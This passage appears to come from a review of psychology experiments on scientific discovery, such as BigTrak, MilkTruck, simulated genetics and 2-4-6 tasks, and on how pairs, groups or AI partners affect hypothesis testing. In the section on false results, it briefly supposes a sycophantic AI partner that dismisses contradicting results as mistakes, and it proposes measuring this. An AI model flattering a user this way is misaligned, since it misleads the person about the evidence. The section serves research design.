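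| IV | Several instructions, N equal to the length | The whole program | The key may repeat the whole program, or the first N instructions | 10% | 11% |
| V | Several instructions, N greater than the length | The whole program | N may seem irrelevant | 20% | 7% |
| VI | One instruction, N greater than 2 | That instruction | N does not count repetitions | 13% | 14% |

Experiments in region I rule out almost nothing, although the simplicity of the programs makes it look like a sensible place to start. Even a counting hypothesis can fit the result there when N is 2, since "repeat twice" might mean that the instruction runs twice in all. The program A B C D, RPT 2 belongs to region III, where the eight hypotheses all predict something different, assuming that no two neighbouring instructions are identical. A single experiment there can eliminate seven of them, though it can't rule out every other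 possible rule.

The shortest program in region III has three instructions and an N of 2, which also makes its result easy to follow. Fay and colleagues treat this program as the ideal experiment. In a later computer-based version of the task, adults ran it five times as often as expected by chance, and children ran it less often than chance.

### Theorists and Experimenters

Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule. On average, they took 19.8 minutes and ran 18.2 programs. The students ran 364 programs, and 304 of them used the RPT key. Most of the rest were control runs, in which a student ran a program without RPT before adding it.

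Dunbar and Klahr classified 13 students as Experimenters because they recognised from a result in region III that N selects what to repeat. These students first tested and gave up on several counting hypotheses. They then ran about six experiments each without stating a hypothesis, varying N and the program length. When one of these experiments fell in region III, they noticed that the last N instructions had run again.

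The other seven, the Theorists, reached the idea without needing a result from region III. They had seen the key repeat the last instruction in some programs and the whole program in others. A counting hypothesis only works if the unit stays the same, so they rejected all such hypotheses and searched their memory for another role N might have. The student in the short session was a Theorist by this definition, because he stated the rule before his first experiment in region III.

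The Theorists took 11.4 minutes on average and the Experimenters 24.5, and the Theorists ran about half as many experiments. This doesn't show that the Experimenters would have done better to think more and test less, because the classification depends on when each student had the crucial idea, and anyone who has it early will need fewer experiments. The seven Theorists may also have known more about programming or been lucky.

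Exploring without a hypothesis can work well if it is orderly. Trickett, Trafton and Raymond (1998), in *Exploration in the Experiment Space*, asked students to find which of three switches had no effect on a rollercoaster. The switches had only eight possible combinations. Some students solved this problem five times, while others solved five problems with the same structure but different stories. In the second group, the share who gave the right answer for the right reason rose from 29% on the first problem to 71% on the last, and the share who tried the combinations in a systematic order rose from 29% to 92%. Hardly any of them described a strategy for testing hypotheses.

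Systematic students were also more likely to notice immediately when two settings gave the same ride, which may be why being systematic helped. But the experimenters did not assign anyone to be systematic, so students may have become systematic because they had begun to understand the problem. Also, a student who states no hypothesis may still have one in mind, which is a problem for the BigTrak figures too.

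### Thinking of the rule before any experiment

If the Theorists found the idea by searching memory, people should be able to think of the correct rule without seeing any results. In a second study, Dunbar and Klahr taught ten undergraduates the basic commands and asked them how RPT might work before letting them use it. The experimenter then asked what other people might have proposed and what the designers might have considered. The students proposed 4.2 hypotheses on average. All but two first proposed that N is a counter, but seven went on to suggest that N selects what to repeat, and five named the correct rule.

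All ten then found the rule by experiment, taking an average of 6.2 minutes and 5.7 experiments. Those who had not thought of the rule in advance found it only after an experiment in region III, as the Experimenters had.

Students in the first study needed about three times as long as those in the second and ran about 15 experiments with the key. This doesn't establish that listing hypotheses speeds up discovery, because Dunbar and Klahr did not randomly assign students to list hypotheses or go straight to experiments. The ten students in the second study may have been quicker for other reasons. A fair comparison should also include the time they spent listing hypotheses before the experiments. When asking for hypotheses, the experimenter also hinted that the obvious one might be wrong by saying that other people had proposed a wide variety.

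In the second study, half of the participants produced the correct rule from memory. To find out whether listing helps, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some people to list and give the others the same amount of extra time with the device.

### Children who ran the right tests

Dunbar and Klahr gave the first version of the task to 22 children aged 8 to 11. All had taken 45 hours of lessons in LOGO, a programming language much like BigTrak's. On average, they worked for 20 minutes, about as long as the adults, and ran 13 programs. Only two found the rule, but 14 were certain that they had.

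The children ran the same proportion of their experiments in region III as the adults did, but fewer experiments overall, so each child ran about two there and each adult two or three. The groups differed more in their conclusions. Adults used results from region III to work out the correct rule. Three children saw the last two instructions run again after RPT 2 and concluded that the key repeats the last two instructions N times. Other children saw RPT 2 repeat a program only once and decided that the key repeats the program N − 1 or N/2 times, both of which equal one when N is 2. None of the 20 children who failed thought of N as selecting what to repeat.

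Each of these hypotheses fit the latest result, but the children rarely checked them against earlier ones. Even when they knew of a result that contradicted their hypothesis, they said the tank usually worked the way they thought. They may have lacked the knowledge to imagine another role for N, or not realised that a rule has to fit all the results. They may also have forgotten the earlier results, since participants in the BigTrak task had to rely on their own memory (Schunn and Klahr, 2000, *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery*). Showing a list of past programs and results on a screen would help separate forgetting from the other explanations.

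Telling the children the missing idea may not have helped, judging by the later study in which the experimenter began by suggesting a false rule. When the experimenter suggested that N counts repetitions, nearly everyone accepted that rule or another counting rule before running any experiment. When the experimenter suggested that N selects what to repeat, all the adults accepted the suggestion, though many also added hypotheses of their own, usually counting ones. Fay and colleagues report that only 63% of sixth-graders and 12% of third-graders accepted it. Klahr adds that when the actual rule was implausible, 56% of the adults found it but only 13% of the children did. A hypothesis that sounds absurd to someone may therefore have little effect on their search, even if it comes from a person who should know.

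### How many spaces are there?

In BigTrak, the fairly obvious way to describe a result is to list which instructions ran again. In MilkTruck, a harder task that Klahr and Christian Schunn studied, students also had to work out which features of the results were worth describing. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) therefore divides each of the two spaces in two.

They separated a space of data representations from the hypothesis space. A representation is a way of describing results, and a hypothesis is a claim, stated in those terms, about what caused them. At first, students described a result as a series of single moves, such as the third step moving to fourth place. Later they described the same kind of result as a reordering of the program's last five steps.

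They also separated a space of experimental paradigms from the experiment space. A paradigm is a type of experiment that specifies what to vary and what to keep constant, while the experiment space contains the particular settings. Students began with short programs they chose with little thought, and later planned series of runs, such as five runs of one program with a single number changed each time.

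Two letter puzzles show the difference between changing a hypothesis and changing a representation. People can continue A B M C D M just by looking for a pattern in the alphabet. For O T T F F S S, they try more and more complicated alphabetical patterns until they consider that the letters might stand for something else. These are the first letters of one, two, three and so on, so the next is E. Schunn and Klahr (1996), in *The problem of problem spaces*, argue that only the second puzzle involves a search for a representation.

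They propose three criteria for adding a space. First, it should contain different things from the existing spaces, and people should search it for a different purpose. Second, there should be evidence that people search it, at least sometimes at a different time and by different methods. Third, a computer model of the task should be able to represent it separately. Under the second criterion, the number of spaces depends on the person as well as the task, because an expert who picks a good representation at once does not search for one.

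Others have proposed different numbers of spaces. Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, also mentions spaces of problems, phenomena and instruments, and Klahr has suggested one for communication, which covers choices such as what to read and how to present results. Burns and Vollmeyer prefer three spaces in a hierarchy, where a person's general model of the task determines which rules seem possible, and the rules determine which instances are relevant. Burns (1996), in *Building a theory of problem solving and scientific discovery*, reports that David Wolf, Jonathan Beskin and Eric Dietrich saw no need for more than one space.

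It is hard to see what observation would settle how many spaces there are. Burns and Vollmeyer themselves complain that describing problem solving as search makes no testable predictions, and much the same could be said of the number of spaces. The boundaries between spaces can also be unclear. Dunbar and Klahr called the change from counting to selecting a change of representation, years before representations were treated as a separate space, but it is also plainly a change of hypothesis. In practice, an experimenter needs two observers reading the same record to agree on which kind of change occurred. They are more likely to agree when separating hypotheses from experiments than when making the finer distinctions, because they can read the program a person enters.

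### Finding where a partner makes a difference

Suppose that more people find the RPT rule with an AI partner than without one. The partner may have changed which hypotheses they considered, which tests they ran or how they read the results, and the BigTrak studies suggest a way to measure each:

- For hypotheses, the experimenter can ask people to list possible rules before the first test, as in the second study, and see whether the partner adds any in which N selects what to repeat. It also matters whether people accept the additions.
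- For tests, the program record shows how soon people reach region III and how often they return to regions that can't separate the remaining hypotheses.
- For the reading of results, everyone can see the same result from region III and say which rules still fit. People who have the same evidence but draw different conclusions differ in interpretation, as the children and adults seem to have done.

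What help is useful depends on where the search has gone wrong. A partner that suggested A B C D, RPT 2 would probably have saved many of the Experimenters a lot of time. The same suggestion might have done little for the three children who had already seen such a result and fitted it into a counting rule. They needed another idea about N, or a reminder of an earlier result that contradicted their rule.

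One kind of help can also be mistaken for another. If the partner suggests that N selects what to repeat, the person will probably run programs in region III to check the idea, so the person's tests improve even though the partner proposed none. To separate these effects, an experimenter could randomly assign people to partners that offer only hypotheses, only tests or only interpretations.

The record of hypotheses also depends on what people say aloud. Someone talking to a partner may state ideas that a person working alone would keep private, and so appear to have considered more hypotheses. Asking everyone to write down their current hypothesis before each test would make the records more comparable. This might change how people search, but both groups would be asked to do it.

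## Simulated laboratories and what they add

BigTrak has one unknown key, never gives a false result, and takes most adults about 20 minutes to work out. Psychologists have also built microworlds that resemble research more closely, with a real scientific subject, a law in several parts, or results that may be wrong. These additions make it harder to tell why people fail, because more things can go wrong at once.

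### Artificial universes

In 1977 Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney had students study shapes on a computer screen by firing a particle at them. Dim shapes had an invisible boundary that stopped the particle, and bright shapes had no effect. The experimenters arranged the first displays to suggest that the kind of shape, such as a triangle, determined whether the particle stopped. Students then chose between pairs of displays, one likely to agree with their hypothesis and the other suited to testing an alternative. The experimenters told some students to confirm their hypothesis and others to disprove it, but most chose the display likely to agree with it, whatever their instructions. Students who saw a clear contradiction usually gave up their hypothesis, so students had more trouble finding contrary evidence than accepting it.

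In 1978 the same researchers reported on a more complicated universe, in which many objects affected a moving particle. They taught some participants to consider several hypotheses and try to disprove them. Nobody found the complete law, and the training didn't help. One possible reason is that a first hypothesis about a complicated law is often partly right, and someone who drops it at the first contrary result also discards the correct part.

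### Molecular genetics

Most tasks of this kind use arbitrary rules that call for little prior knowledge. In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, Dunbar (1989) tried to get closer to real science by giving students a problem that François Jacob and Jacques Monod had won a Nobel Prize for solving. The bacterium *E. coli* can break down lactose for energy, but it makes the necessary enzymes only when lactose is present. Jacob and Monod discovered that certain genes block their production until lactose arrives.

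The participants were twenty McGill University undergraduates who had taken an introductory biology course but didn't know about gene regulation. They first learned, on a computer, how one gene can switch others on. They then had up to 90 minutes to find out how three new genes, I, O and P, might control enzyme production. They could choose one of six amounts of lactose, including none. They could also remove a gene, or add a second chromosome with or without a missing gene. This allowed 120 different experiments, and the screen showed a table of all results so far.

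A normal bacterium made half as much enzyme as there was lactose. Removing P changed nothing, because P had no function. Removing I raised the output to 876 and removing O raised it to 527, even when there was no lactose. Production without lactose strongly suggests that I and O normally hold production back.

All 20 students began with the idea that one or more of the genes switched production on, as in their training. They looked for a gene whose removal would stop production, but there wasn't one. Six of them then lowered their standard of evidence and decided that P was the controller because output was lowest without it, although each had run at least one experiment that contradicted this. They never tried an experiment without lactose, which seemed unnecessary to someone looking for an activator. Another seven searched systematically for a combination that would produce no enzyme, and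 eventually gave up. The remaining seven began asking why output was so high without I or O, and five of them discovered that these genes inhibit production. Those five had not spent significantly more time or run significantly more experiments than the rest.

Dunbar suspected that the goal of finding an activator had kept the other students from considering inhibition. In a second study with 20 students, he made P a real activator, so that removing it stopped production. This made the mechanism more complicated but let students reach their goal. Nineteen worked out what P did, and 14 discovered that I and O are inhibitors, compared with five in the first study. The average time fell from 60 minutes to 38. Dunbar concluded that confirmation bias comes more from the goal people set themselves than from the hypothesis.

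The improvement is large, but the new mechanism also changed the evidence. Students now saw one removal stop production and two others increase it, and this contrast may itself suggest two kinds of control. Nor could anyone now mistake a gene with no function for the controller. A cleaner experiment would keep the mechanism the same and change only the goal, by asking some people to find the controlling gene and others to explain every result. An AI partner could change the goal in the same way, for instance by asking why so much enzyme appears without I. That question suggests neither a hypothesis nor a test. (Okada and Simon (1995), in *Collaborative discovery in a scientific domain*, later used the same simulated laboratory to compare pairs with people working alone.)

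### MilkTruck

Schunn and Klahr designed MilkTruck to hold people's interest for more than an hour and to give them a lasting record of their experiments. They also wanted prior knowledge to make some hypotheses more plausible than others, and the relation between experiments and hypotheses to be complex.

Participants program a milk truck's delivery round. Each step combines one of five actions, such as delivering eggs or beeping the horn, with one of six houses, and a program can have up to 14 steps. The mystery command, δ, comes at the end, followed by a number N, a white or black triangle, and the letter α or β. The command sorts the last N steps, in ascending order if the triangle is white and descending order if it is black. It sorts by house number if the letter is β, and by the order of the action keys on the keypad if it is α.

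Suppose a program makes the truck beep at house 4, deliver milk to house 5 and deliver eggs to house 6. Adding δ 2, black triangle, β makes the truck visit house 6 before house 5. The white triangle would change nothing, because the steps are already in ascending order. Participants often began with the white triangle and, for this reason, saw no effect.

Twenty-two undergraduates tried the task over two days:

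| Outcome | People | Average experiments | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the rule | 11 | 49.5 | 79 minutes |
| Wrongly believed they had found it | 5 | 33.6 | 62 minutes |
| Gave up | 6 | 54.5 | 119 minutes |

The people who gave up had worked longest, so lack of effort doesn't explain their failure. The five who stopped with a wrong answer had run the fewest experiments. The task gave them no sign that they were wrong, and experimenters need a task like this to study premature confidence.

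In the first BigTrak study, people had a hypothesis in mind for more than 70% of their experiments. In MilkTruck the figure was 39% overall, 51% among those who found the rule and 20% among those who gave up. The incompatible-to-compatible ratio would therefore leave out most MilkTruck experiments. Schunn and Klahr suggest several reasons for the lower figure, including that the symbol δ gives no hint of its function and that the on-screen record makes it harder to ignore old results that contradict a new idea.

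People had to make three discoveries: that N selects the last steps, that the actions and house numbers matter, and that the command sorts. Between 16 and 18 of the 22 people made each one, in no fixed order. The nine people whose hypotheses Schunn and Klahr analysed in detail produced about 32 each. People built up the rule in pieces, and a new hypothesis often added to an earlier one without replacing it. For example, someone who knew that the black triangle gave descending order with α, and also with β, could conclude that it always meant descending order. The discovery rate is therefore a crude measure here, since it scores someone who made two of the three discoveries the same as someone who made none. An experimenter could score each discovery separately and see which ones an AI partner helped with.

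When they were stuck, several of those who found the rule set aside the confusing combination of triangle and letter, worked on another, and then came back. None of the others did this. One physics student, baffled by the white triangle, switched to the black one. He then ran two programs that differed only in the letter, which he had not done before, and kept making this kind of comparison until he solved the task. Still, the strategy appears in only a few records, and it may be a result of making progress as much as a cause of it.

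MilkTruck also shows how long people can take to find out what to look at. At the end of each round the animated driver gets out and jumps up and down, a detail Schunn and Klahr included partly for fun. One student began by counting the jumps, then studied the truck's route, and only much later studied the order of the actions. An AI partner could have saved him a lot of time by telling him to ignore the driver.

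People proposed 79% of their hypotheses while reading the latest result and only 5% while looking back at earlier results in the on-screen record. They seem to have used the record mainly to check ideas they already had. A partner that noticed patterns across old results might therefore contribute something that a memory aid doesn't.

### When some of the results are wrong

In the tasks described so far, the feedback is always correct. Scientists also have to decide whether to believe a result, so they can keep a hypothesis that the result contradicts by rejecting the result.

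Gorman (1986), in *How the possibility of error affects falsification*, told groups of four people that up to 20% of the answers to their tests might be wrong, though every answer was correct. About 60% of the time, groups dismissed results that contradicted their hypothesis as errors. About 40% of the time, they recognised that there was no error, but spent so long repeating tests to check this that they didn't test their hypotheses adequately. Groups told to disconfirm their hypotheses had done best in an earlier study with the same rules and no mention of error, but they had no advantage here. The few successful groups both tried to disprove their hypotheses and repeated tests.

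Repeating a test is the obvious way to detect an error, but it uses up tests. In *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference*, Gorman (1989) examined this problem in four experiments based on the 2-4-6 task. When people could run as many tests as they liked, those who thought errors were possible ran more tests. In another experiment, he limited the number of tests and made each answer depend on earlier ones. People who thought errors were possible then solved the problem less often than people who didn't, even though all the answers were still correct. When 20% of the answers were wrong, people found the rule less often, took longer and repeated more tests.

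Blaming error for an unwelcome result can be good reasoning when the rule is broad, though it may look like bias. Suppose that 90 of someone's 100 tests fit the rule and that a random fifth of the answers are reversed. Then 18 of the 90 fitting cases get a false "no", and 8 of the 10 other cases get a true "no". So 18 of the 26 "no" answers are wrong, compared with 2 of the 74 "yes" answers. If half the tests fit the rule, "yes" and "no" answers are equally likely to be wrong.

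Penner and Klahr (1996), in *When to trust the data*, noticed that earlier studies had used rules so broad that true refutations were rare. They asked 120 undergraduates to discover either a broad rule, such as "numbers in ascending order", or a narrow one, such as "consecutive even numbers from 2 to 100". Some of the rules concerned animals instead of numbers. Half the participants received false answers on 20% of their tests, and knew that up to 20% might be false. With broad rules, 64% of the results that people marked as errors contradicted their hypothesis. With narrow rules the figure was 48%, so people do not seem to be especially suspicious of contrary results under every kind of rule. The possibility of error made people hold on to their hypotheses somewhat longer. They changed their hypothesis after 60% of contrary results, compared with 73% among people who received only true answers.

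The errors cut the discovery rate from 48% to 17%, even though people who received them ran about twice as many tests. Half of these people never repeated a test. The rest chose fairly well which tests to repeat, since 48% of their repeats were of tests that had received a false answer, compared with the 20% expected by chance. People who found the rule had identified every false "no" they received, while those who failed had identified 56%. This difference is partly because knowing the rule makes errors easy to spot.

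A task that sometimes gives false results would be a good place to look for sycophancy. A sycophantic partner can say that any result contradicting the person's hypothesis is probably a mistake, and it will be right often enough to sound convincing. In a task where results are always correct, the same excuse is plainly false. The experimenter knows which results were false, and so can count how often the partner dismissed a correct one as a mistake.

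### Choosing the tests or watching them

When an AI partner runs its own tests, the person only watches, and a recent experiment suggests that this can do harm even when the evidence stays the same. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a version of the blicket detector, a machine that certain objects set off, which psychologists have used since 2000 to study how children learn about causes. They called these objects nexioms to avoid associations with the older task.

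People could put any combination of four objects on the machine. Under a disjunctive rule, any nexiom turns the machine on, while under a conjunctive rule, all the nexioms have to be on it together. Earlier studies had found that adults often miss conjunctive rules, sometimes doing worse than young children, but the adults in those studies had only watched a fixed series of tests.

Samiei and colleagues recruited 306 adults online. One third chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Another third were yoked observers, meaning that each of them watched the tests and results of one person in the first group. The remaining third proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead of their own. Everyone then said which objects were nexioms and chose between the two types of rule. With 51 people in each group, the results for the conjunctive rule were as follows:

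| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw another person's results | 12% | 57% |

Guessing would give about 6% for the objects and 50% for the rule. The observers had the same evidence as the people they watched, so the quality of the tests can't explain the difference between the two groups. People who choose their own tests can check whatever idea they have at that moment, while observers see the results of tests someone else chose. Observers may also have paid less attention, a risk in any online study.

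The people who proposed tests but saw the results of different ones did worst. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests is little use unless people see the results of those tests. But the mismatch must also have been confusing, and that may explain much of the low score. An AI partner that asked for a person's suggestion and then ran a different test could have a similar effect.

The conjunctive rule is harder because a success proves less. If object A turns the machine on by itself, A must be a nexiom. If A and B turn it on together, the cause may be A, B or the combination, and it takes more tests to find out which. There are 32 possible explanations (16 sets of objects times two types of rule), so five perfectly chosen tests would be barely enough. People who chose their own tests ran an average of 9.6 under the conjunctive rule and 6.4 under the disjunctive one. The 34 people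 who got both the objects and the conjunctive rule right averaged 11.2 tests, which implies that the 17 who failed averaged only about six, and some of them probably stopped too soon.

Six language models also did the task, choosing their own tests in 24 sessions for each type of rule:

| Solver | Fully correct, conjunctive | Fully correct, disjunctive | Average tests when correct, conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
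| Adults who chose their tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

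GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, with about as many tests. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models remained below the "top" humans on the conjunctive rule, but those people were chosen for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The 24 sessions covered only six arrangements of nexioms, four times each, so they provide less evidence than 24 different problems would.

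These models are no longer the newest, and a current one might solve nearly every case. The standard nexiom task would then be a poor test of partnership, because a person could get a nearly perfect score by copying the AI system's answer. That would leave almost no room for synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. The task would still be useful for studying what people learn when a partner chooses the tests.

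Researchers can also make the machine's rule harder to discover. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) built versions for AI agents in which the rule changes partway through, the order of the objects matters, or the machine responds only with some probability. The instructions mention only conjunctive and disjunctive rules, so the agent has to work out that it needs another kind.

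### Which tasks include which features of research

None of these tasks has all the features that make research difficult. They most often leave out cost, since a test in most microworlds takes little time. In the table, a limit on the number of tests counts as a cost, because running one test then means giving up another.

| Feature of research | Tasks that include it |
|---|---|
| Noise in the results | 2-4-6 task with false answers; blicket detector that responds with some probability |
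| Prior knowledge that suggests hypotheses | Molecular genetics; BigTrak and MilkTruck, to a lesser extent |
| Cost per test | Eleusis, through penalty cards; 2-4-6 task with a limited number of tests |
| Memory aids | Molecular genetics and MilkTruck, on the screen; 2-4-6 task, on paper |
| Need for a new representation | MilkTruck; blicket detector with a changing rule or one that depends on order |
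| No signal that one is finished | BigTrak; MilkTruck; molecular genetics; nexiom task |

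## What a second human investigator adds

Most people in these studies worked alone, whereas scientists usually have colleagues. An AI partner does work that a colleague could do, so a human pair is the natural comparison for a person working with AI. If people find a rule more often with an AI partner, part of the gain may come from having to explain themselves to somebody, which they would also have to do with a fellow student. Including human pairs in the experiment shows how much an AI partner helps beyond what a human partner would.

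### Two chances are better than one

Pairs should do better than individuals even if the partners never speak to each other. Suppose that each solver finds the rule with probability m. If n solvers work separately, they all fail with probability (1 − m)^n, so at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − m)^n.

If individuals succeed 40% of the time, at least one of two people working separately will succeed 64% of the time, and at least one of four will succeed 87% of the time. Two people who work separately and are scored by the better result are called a nominal pair. If real pairs succeeded 60% of the time, they would beat individuals by 20 percentage points but still do slightly worse than nominal pairs.

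The formula applies to one rule at a time. Suppose 90% of people find one rule and 10% find another. Nominal pairs would find the easy rule 99% of the time and the hard one 19% of the time, an average of 59%. Applying the formula to the average individual success rate of 50% would instead give 75%. The formula also assumes that the partners' chances of success are unrelated. Friends may have similar abilities and so be more likely to fail together, in which case a nominal pair of friends would do worse than the formula implies.

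A nominal pair has an advantage over a real one because it can run two full sets of tests and gets credit if either answer is right, without anyone having to work out which. Real partners usually have to agree on one answer, so they need some skill just to match a nominal pair.

For solvers with different success rates p and q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If a person succeeds 40% of the time and an AI system succeeds 70% of the time, their nominal pair succeeds 82% of the time. This is a higher threshold than the 70% that a pair must beat to show synergy.

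The comparison doesn't control for effort. *Effort and Performance*, a study of what distinguishes groups from individuals, points out that people may behave differently because they belong to a group or share its payoff, even if they never interact. Some may leave the work to others. An experimenter could check for this by telling some people who work separately that they will share a score with a partner.

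### Nine pairs in the genetics laboratory

Okada and Simon compared nine pairs with nine single students on Dunbar's molecular genetics problem. All were male science undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon, and the students in each pair were friends. Pairs had to agree on how the genes worked, while single students talked aloud as they experimented. The pairs' final hypotheses scored an average of 2.89 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.67 for the single students.

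Okada and Simon built nominal pairs by combining each single student with every other and taking the higher score. These 36 combinations (they report 72, counting each one twice) averaged 2.17. Having two chances therefore accounts for 0.50 of the 1.22-point difference, leaving 0.72 for interaction or luck. The reported p-value for the remaining difference is .06, which is too low because the test treats the combinations as separate cases even though each student appears in eight of them.

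All the single students and all but one of the pairs began with a wrong hypothesis, so the pairs did not start with better ideas. Both groups ran an average of 13.89 experiments and covered almost the same share of the crucial types, 89% for pairs and 87% for single students. A real pair thus outscored a nominal pair while running about half as many experiments. The two groups had similar school test scores, and pairs took 29 minutes on average, compared with 23 for single students. Neither the difference in test scores nor the difference in time is statistically significant, but with nine sessions in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

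The conversations differed more. Okada and Simon divided each session into the periods between experiments and recorded what people said in each:

| What people said | Pairs | Single students | Nominal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses stated | 29.6 | 14.0 | 28.0 |
| Different types of hypothesis | 10.4 | 7.8 | 13.1 |
| Periods with an alternative hypothesis | 25% | 6% | 11% |
| Periods with a justification from results | 41% | 24% | 31% |
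| Periods with an argument about a justification | 24% | 9% | 15% |

Two students working separately produced about as many hypotheses as a real pair, and more types of hypothesis. The real pairs more often considered alternatives and argued about the evidence. They also asked for a justification in 11% of periods, compared with 1% for single students. Pairs answered 80% of their requests for any kind of explanation, while single students answered 44% of theirs. (A single student's remark such as "I wonder how it happened" counted as a request.) Some of the difference may only be in what people say aloud.

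Talking more did not by itself predict a better score. Among the pairs, the best predictor was the share of crucial experiments they had run, which accounted for 78% of the variation in their scores. Among the single students it accounted for 3%. Okada and Simon suspected that pairs made better use of these experiments because they discussed them, so they sorted all 18 sessions by both measures. Here explanation means stating hypotheses and discussing how to justify them:

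| Crucial experiments | Much explanation | Little explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ran all of them | 3.75 | 2.00 |
| Missed some | 1.75 | 1.83 |

Only people who did both scored well. This makes sense, because discussion can't make up for experiments that nobody ran, and the BigTrak children had shown that people can run the right experiment and misread it. But the averages imply that each cell had only four sessions, except the last, which had six, so the 3.75 is an average of four sessions. Okada and Simon also chose this analysis after simpler ones had found no link between talk and success. The idea that success requires both is a good hypothesis for a larger study to test.

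### Groups of four

Laughlin and Futoran (1985), in *Collective induction*, asked 240 undergraduates, alone or in groups of four, to find a rule that divided a deck of playing cards into cards that fit and cards that didn't. On each turn, group members wrote down their own hypotheses, agreed on a group hypothesis and chose a card to test. Groups ended with the correct rule more often than individuals did. Both groups and individuals did best when nobody told them to confirm or disconfirm their hypotheses.

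The written hypotheses show that groups were very good at adopting the correct hypothesis once a member had proposed it, but did not reach it if no member had. Laughlin and Futoran conclude that the groups' advantage came from evaluating hypotheses better, not from forming better ones.

This also suggests why such groups wouldn't beat a nominal group. If a group always recognises the right answer but its members think of nothing they wouldn't have thought of alone, it succeeds exactly as often as at least one of four people working separately would. Miwa applied the formula to Laughlin and Futoran's results and found that the groups did no better than this.

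*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups with sets of four people working separately, ranked from best to worst. In the first experiment, groups produced correct hypotheses only as often as the second-best individual. That can be a large shortfall. If each person has a 40% chance of finding a rule, at least one of four will find it 87% of the time, but at least two will find it only 52% of the time. The groups did match the best individual at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence had already ruled out. In a second experiment, with more evidence and more time, they matched the best individual on both measures. Groups therefore seem to need more time to recognise a correct idea than to reject a bad one. In the first experiment, groups also proposed some hypotheses that no member had proposed individually, but very few of these were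 correct.

Freedman (1992), in *Scientific Induction*, gave the 2-4-6 task to 24 individuals and 24 groups of about four, using the very broad rule "any three different numbers". Half of them stated one hypothesis with each test and half had to state two. Freedman did not calculate a nominal baseline, but the reported averages and test statistics imply how many succeeded in each condition, and the formula does the rest:

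| Hypotheses per test | Individuals | Nominal groups of four | Real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 of 12 (33%) | 80% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Two | 1 of 12 (8%) | 29% | 8 of 12 (67%) |

With one hypothesis per test, groups succeeded about as often as at least one of four people working separately would be expected to. With two, they succeeded more than twice as often as expected. Groups may find it easier to work with two hypotheses at once, and 75% of their tests fit one hypothesis but not the other, compared with 48% for individuals. However, the expected rate of 29% for two hypotheses is based on only one success among 12 individuals. If three had succeeded, the expected rate would have been 68% and the groups would have had no advantage.

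Other evidence is also mixed. According to Freedman, Michael Gorman and colleagues found in 1984 that interacting groups did as well as the best members of groups that did not interact. *Effort and Performance* cites a 2002 study by Laughlin, Bonner and Miner in which groups outperformed even their most capable members. *A laboratory study on collaborative problem solving by taking different perspectives* (Hayashi, Miwa and Morita, 2007) reviews earlier work and concludes that groups usually do no better than the nominal baseline, and often do worse. The exceptions tend to be groups whose members have different knowledge or viewpoints.

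### Two programs that share only their results

Partners in a conversation exchange hypotheses, results and objections all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these helps. Miwa isolated the sharing of results with a simulation in which two programs took turns running tests on the 2-4-6 task. Each program received the result of every test but not the other's hypothesis. Both began with the hypotheses that people usually try first, such as "three even numbers", and then searched at random among others.

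A session ended when each program's hypothesis had survived four results in a row, and it counted as a success if either hypothesis was right. Miwa ran 30 sessions on each of 35 rules, then compared them with sessions in which the same two programs worked separately. Each program followed one of three strategies: only positive tests, only negative tests, or an equal mix of both.

Two programs always did better than one, as the formula predicts, but sharing results never did better than working separately. In three of the six combinations of strategies, sharing did worse, and all three included a program that mixed its tests. One likely reason is that programs with the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of having two chances.

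Miwa then kept half of all tests positive but varied how the two programs divided them. When both programs ran an even mixture, they did worse sharing results than working separately. The more one specialised in positive tests and the other in negative ones, the better they did when sharing, while their performance when working separately stayed about the same. When one program's tests were 87% positive and the other's 13%, or 100% and 0%, sharing and working separately no longer differed significantly. Using different strategies therefore removed the disadvantage of sharing results, but it did not make the pair better than two separate solvers.

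Different strategies can help, as in a sample session where the rule was that all three numbers divide 12. The program that ran only negative tests had settled on the hypothesis "the second number is 4". It tried −17, 3, 12, which fits neither this hypothesis nor the rule, so the answer was no, as the hypothesis predicted. The other program already had the right hypothesis and ran a positive test of it with 2, 12, −12. The answer was yes, which refuted the first program's hypothesis, and that program soon found the rule too. Across many sessions, most of the refutations that one program provided for the other came from positive tests when the rule was narrow and from negative tests when it was broad.

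Miwa still found no gain over separate work after changing how many confirmations ended a session, and under most limits on memory. *Collaborative Hypothesis Testing Processes by Interactive Production Systems* (Miwa, 1999) describes an earlier version that did produce a gain in a few cases.

People don't choose tests as mechanically as Miwa's programs do. Miwa recounts a 1997 experiment by Laughlin and colleagues in which each member of a group of four had to run only positive or only negative tests in a version of Eleusis. The groups ranged from all positive testers to all negative testers. Members of the all-negative groups rarely saw a card that fit the rule, so they got around the instruction by making up a second hypothesis and playing a card that broke it but fit the hypothesis they really had in mind. Miwa's programs reproduced how the share of correct hypotheses varied with the mixture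 of testers, but they didn't use this workaround.

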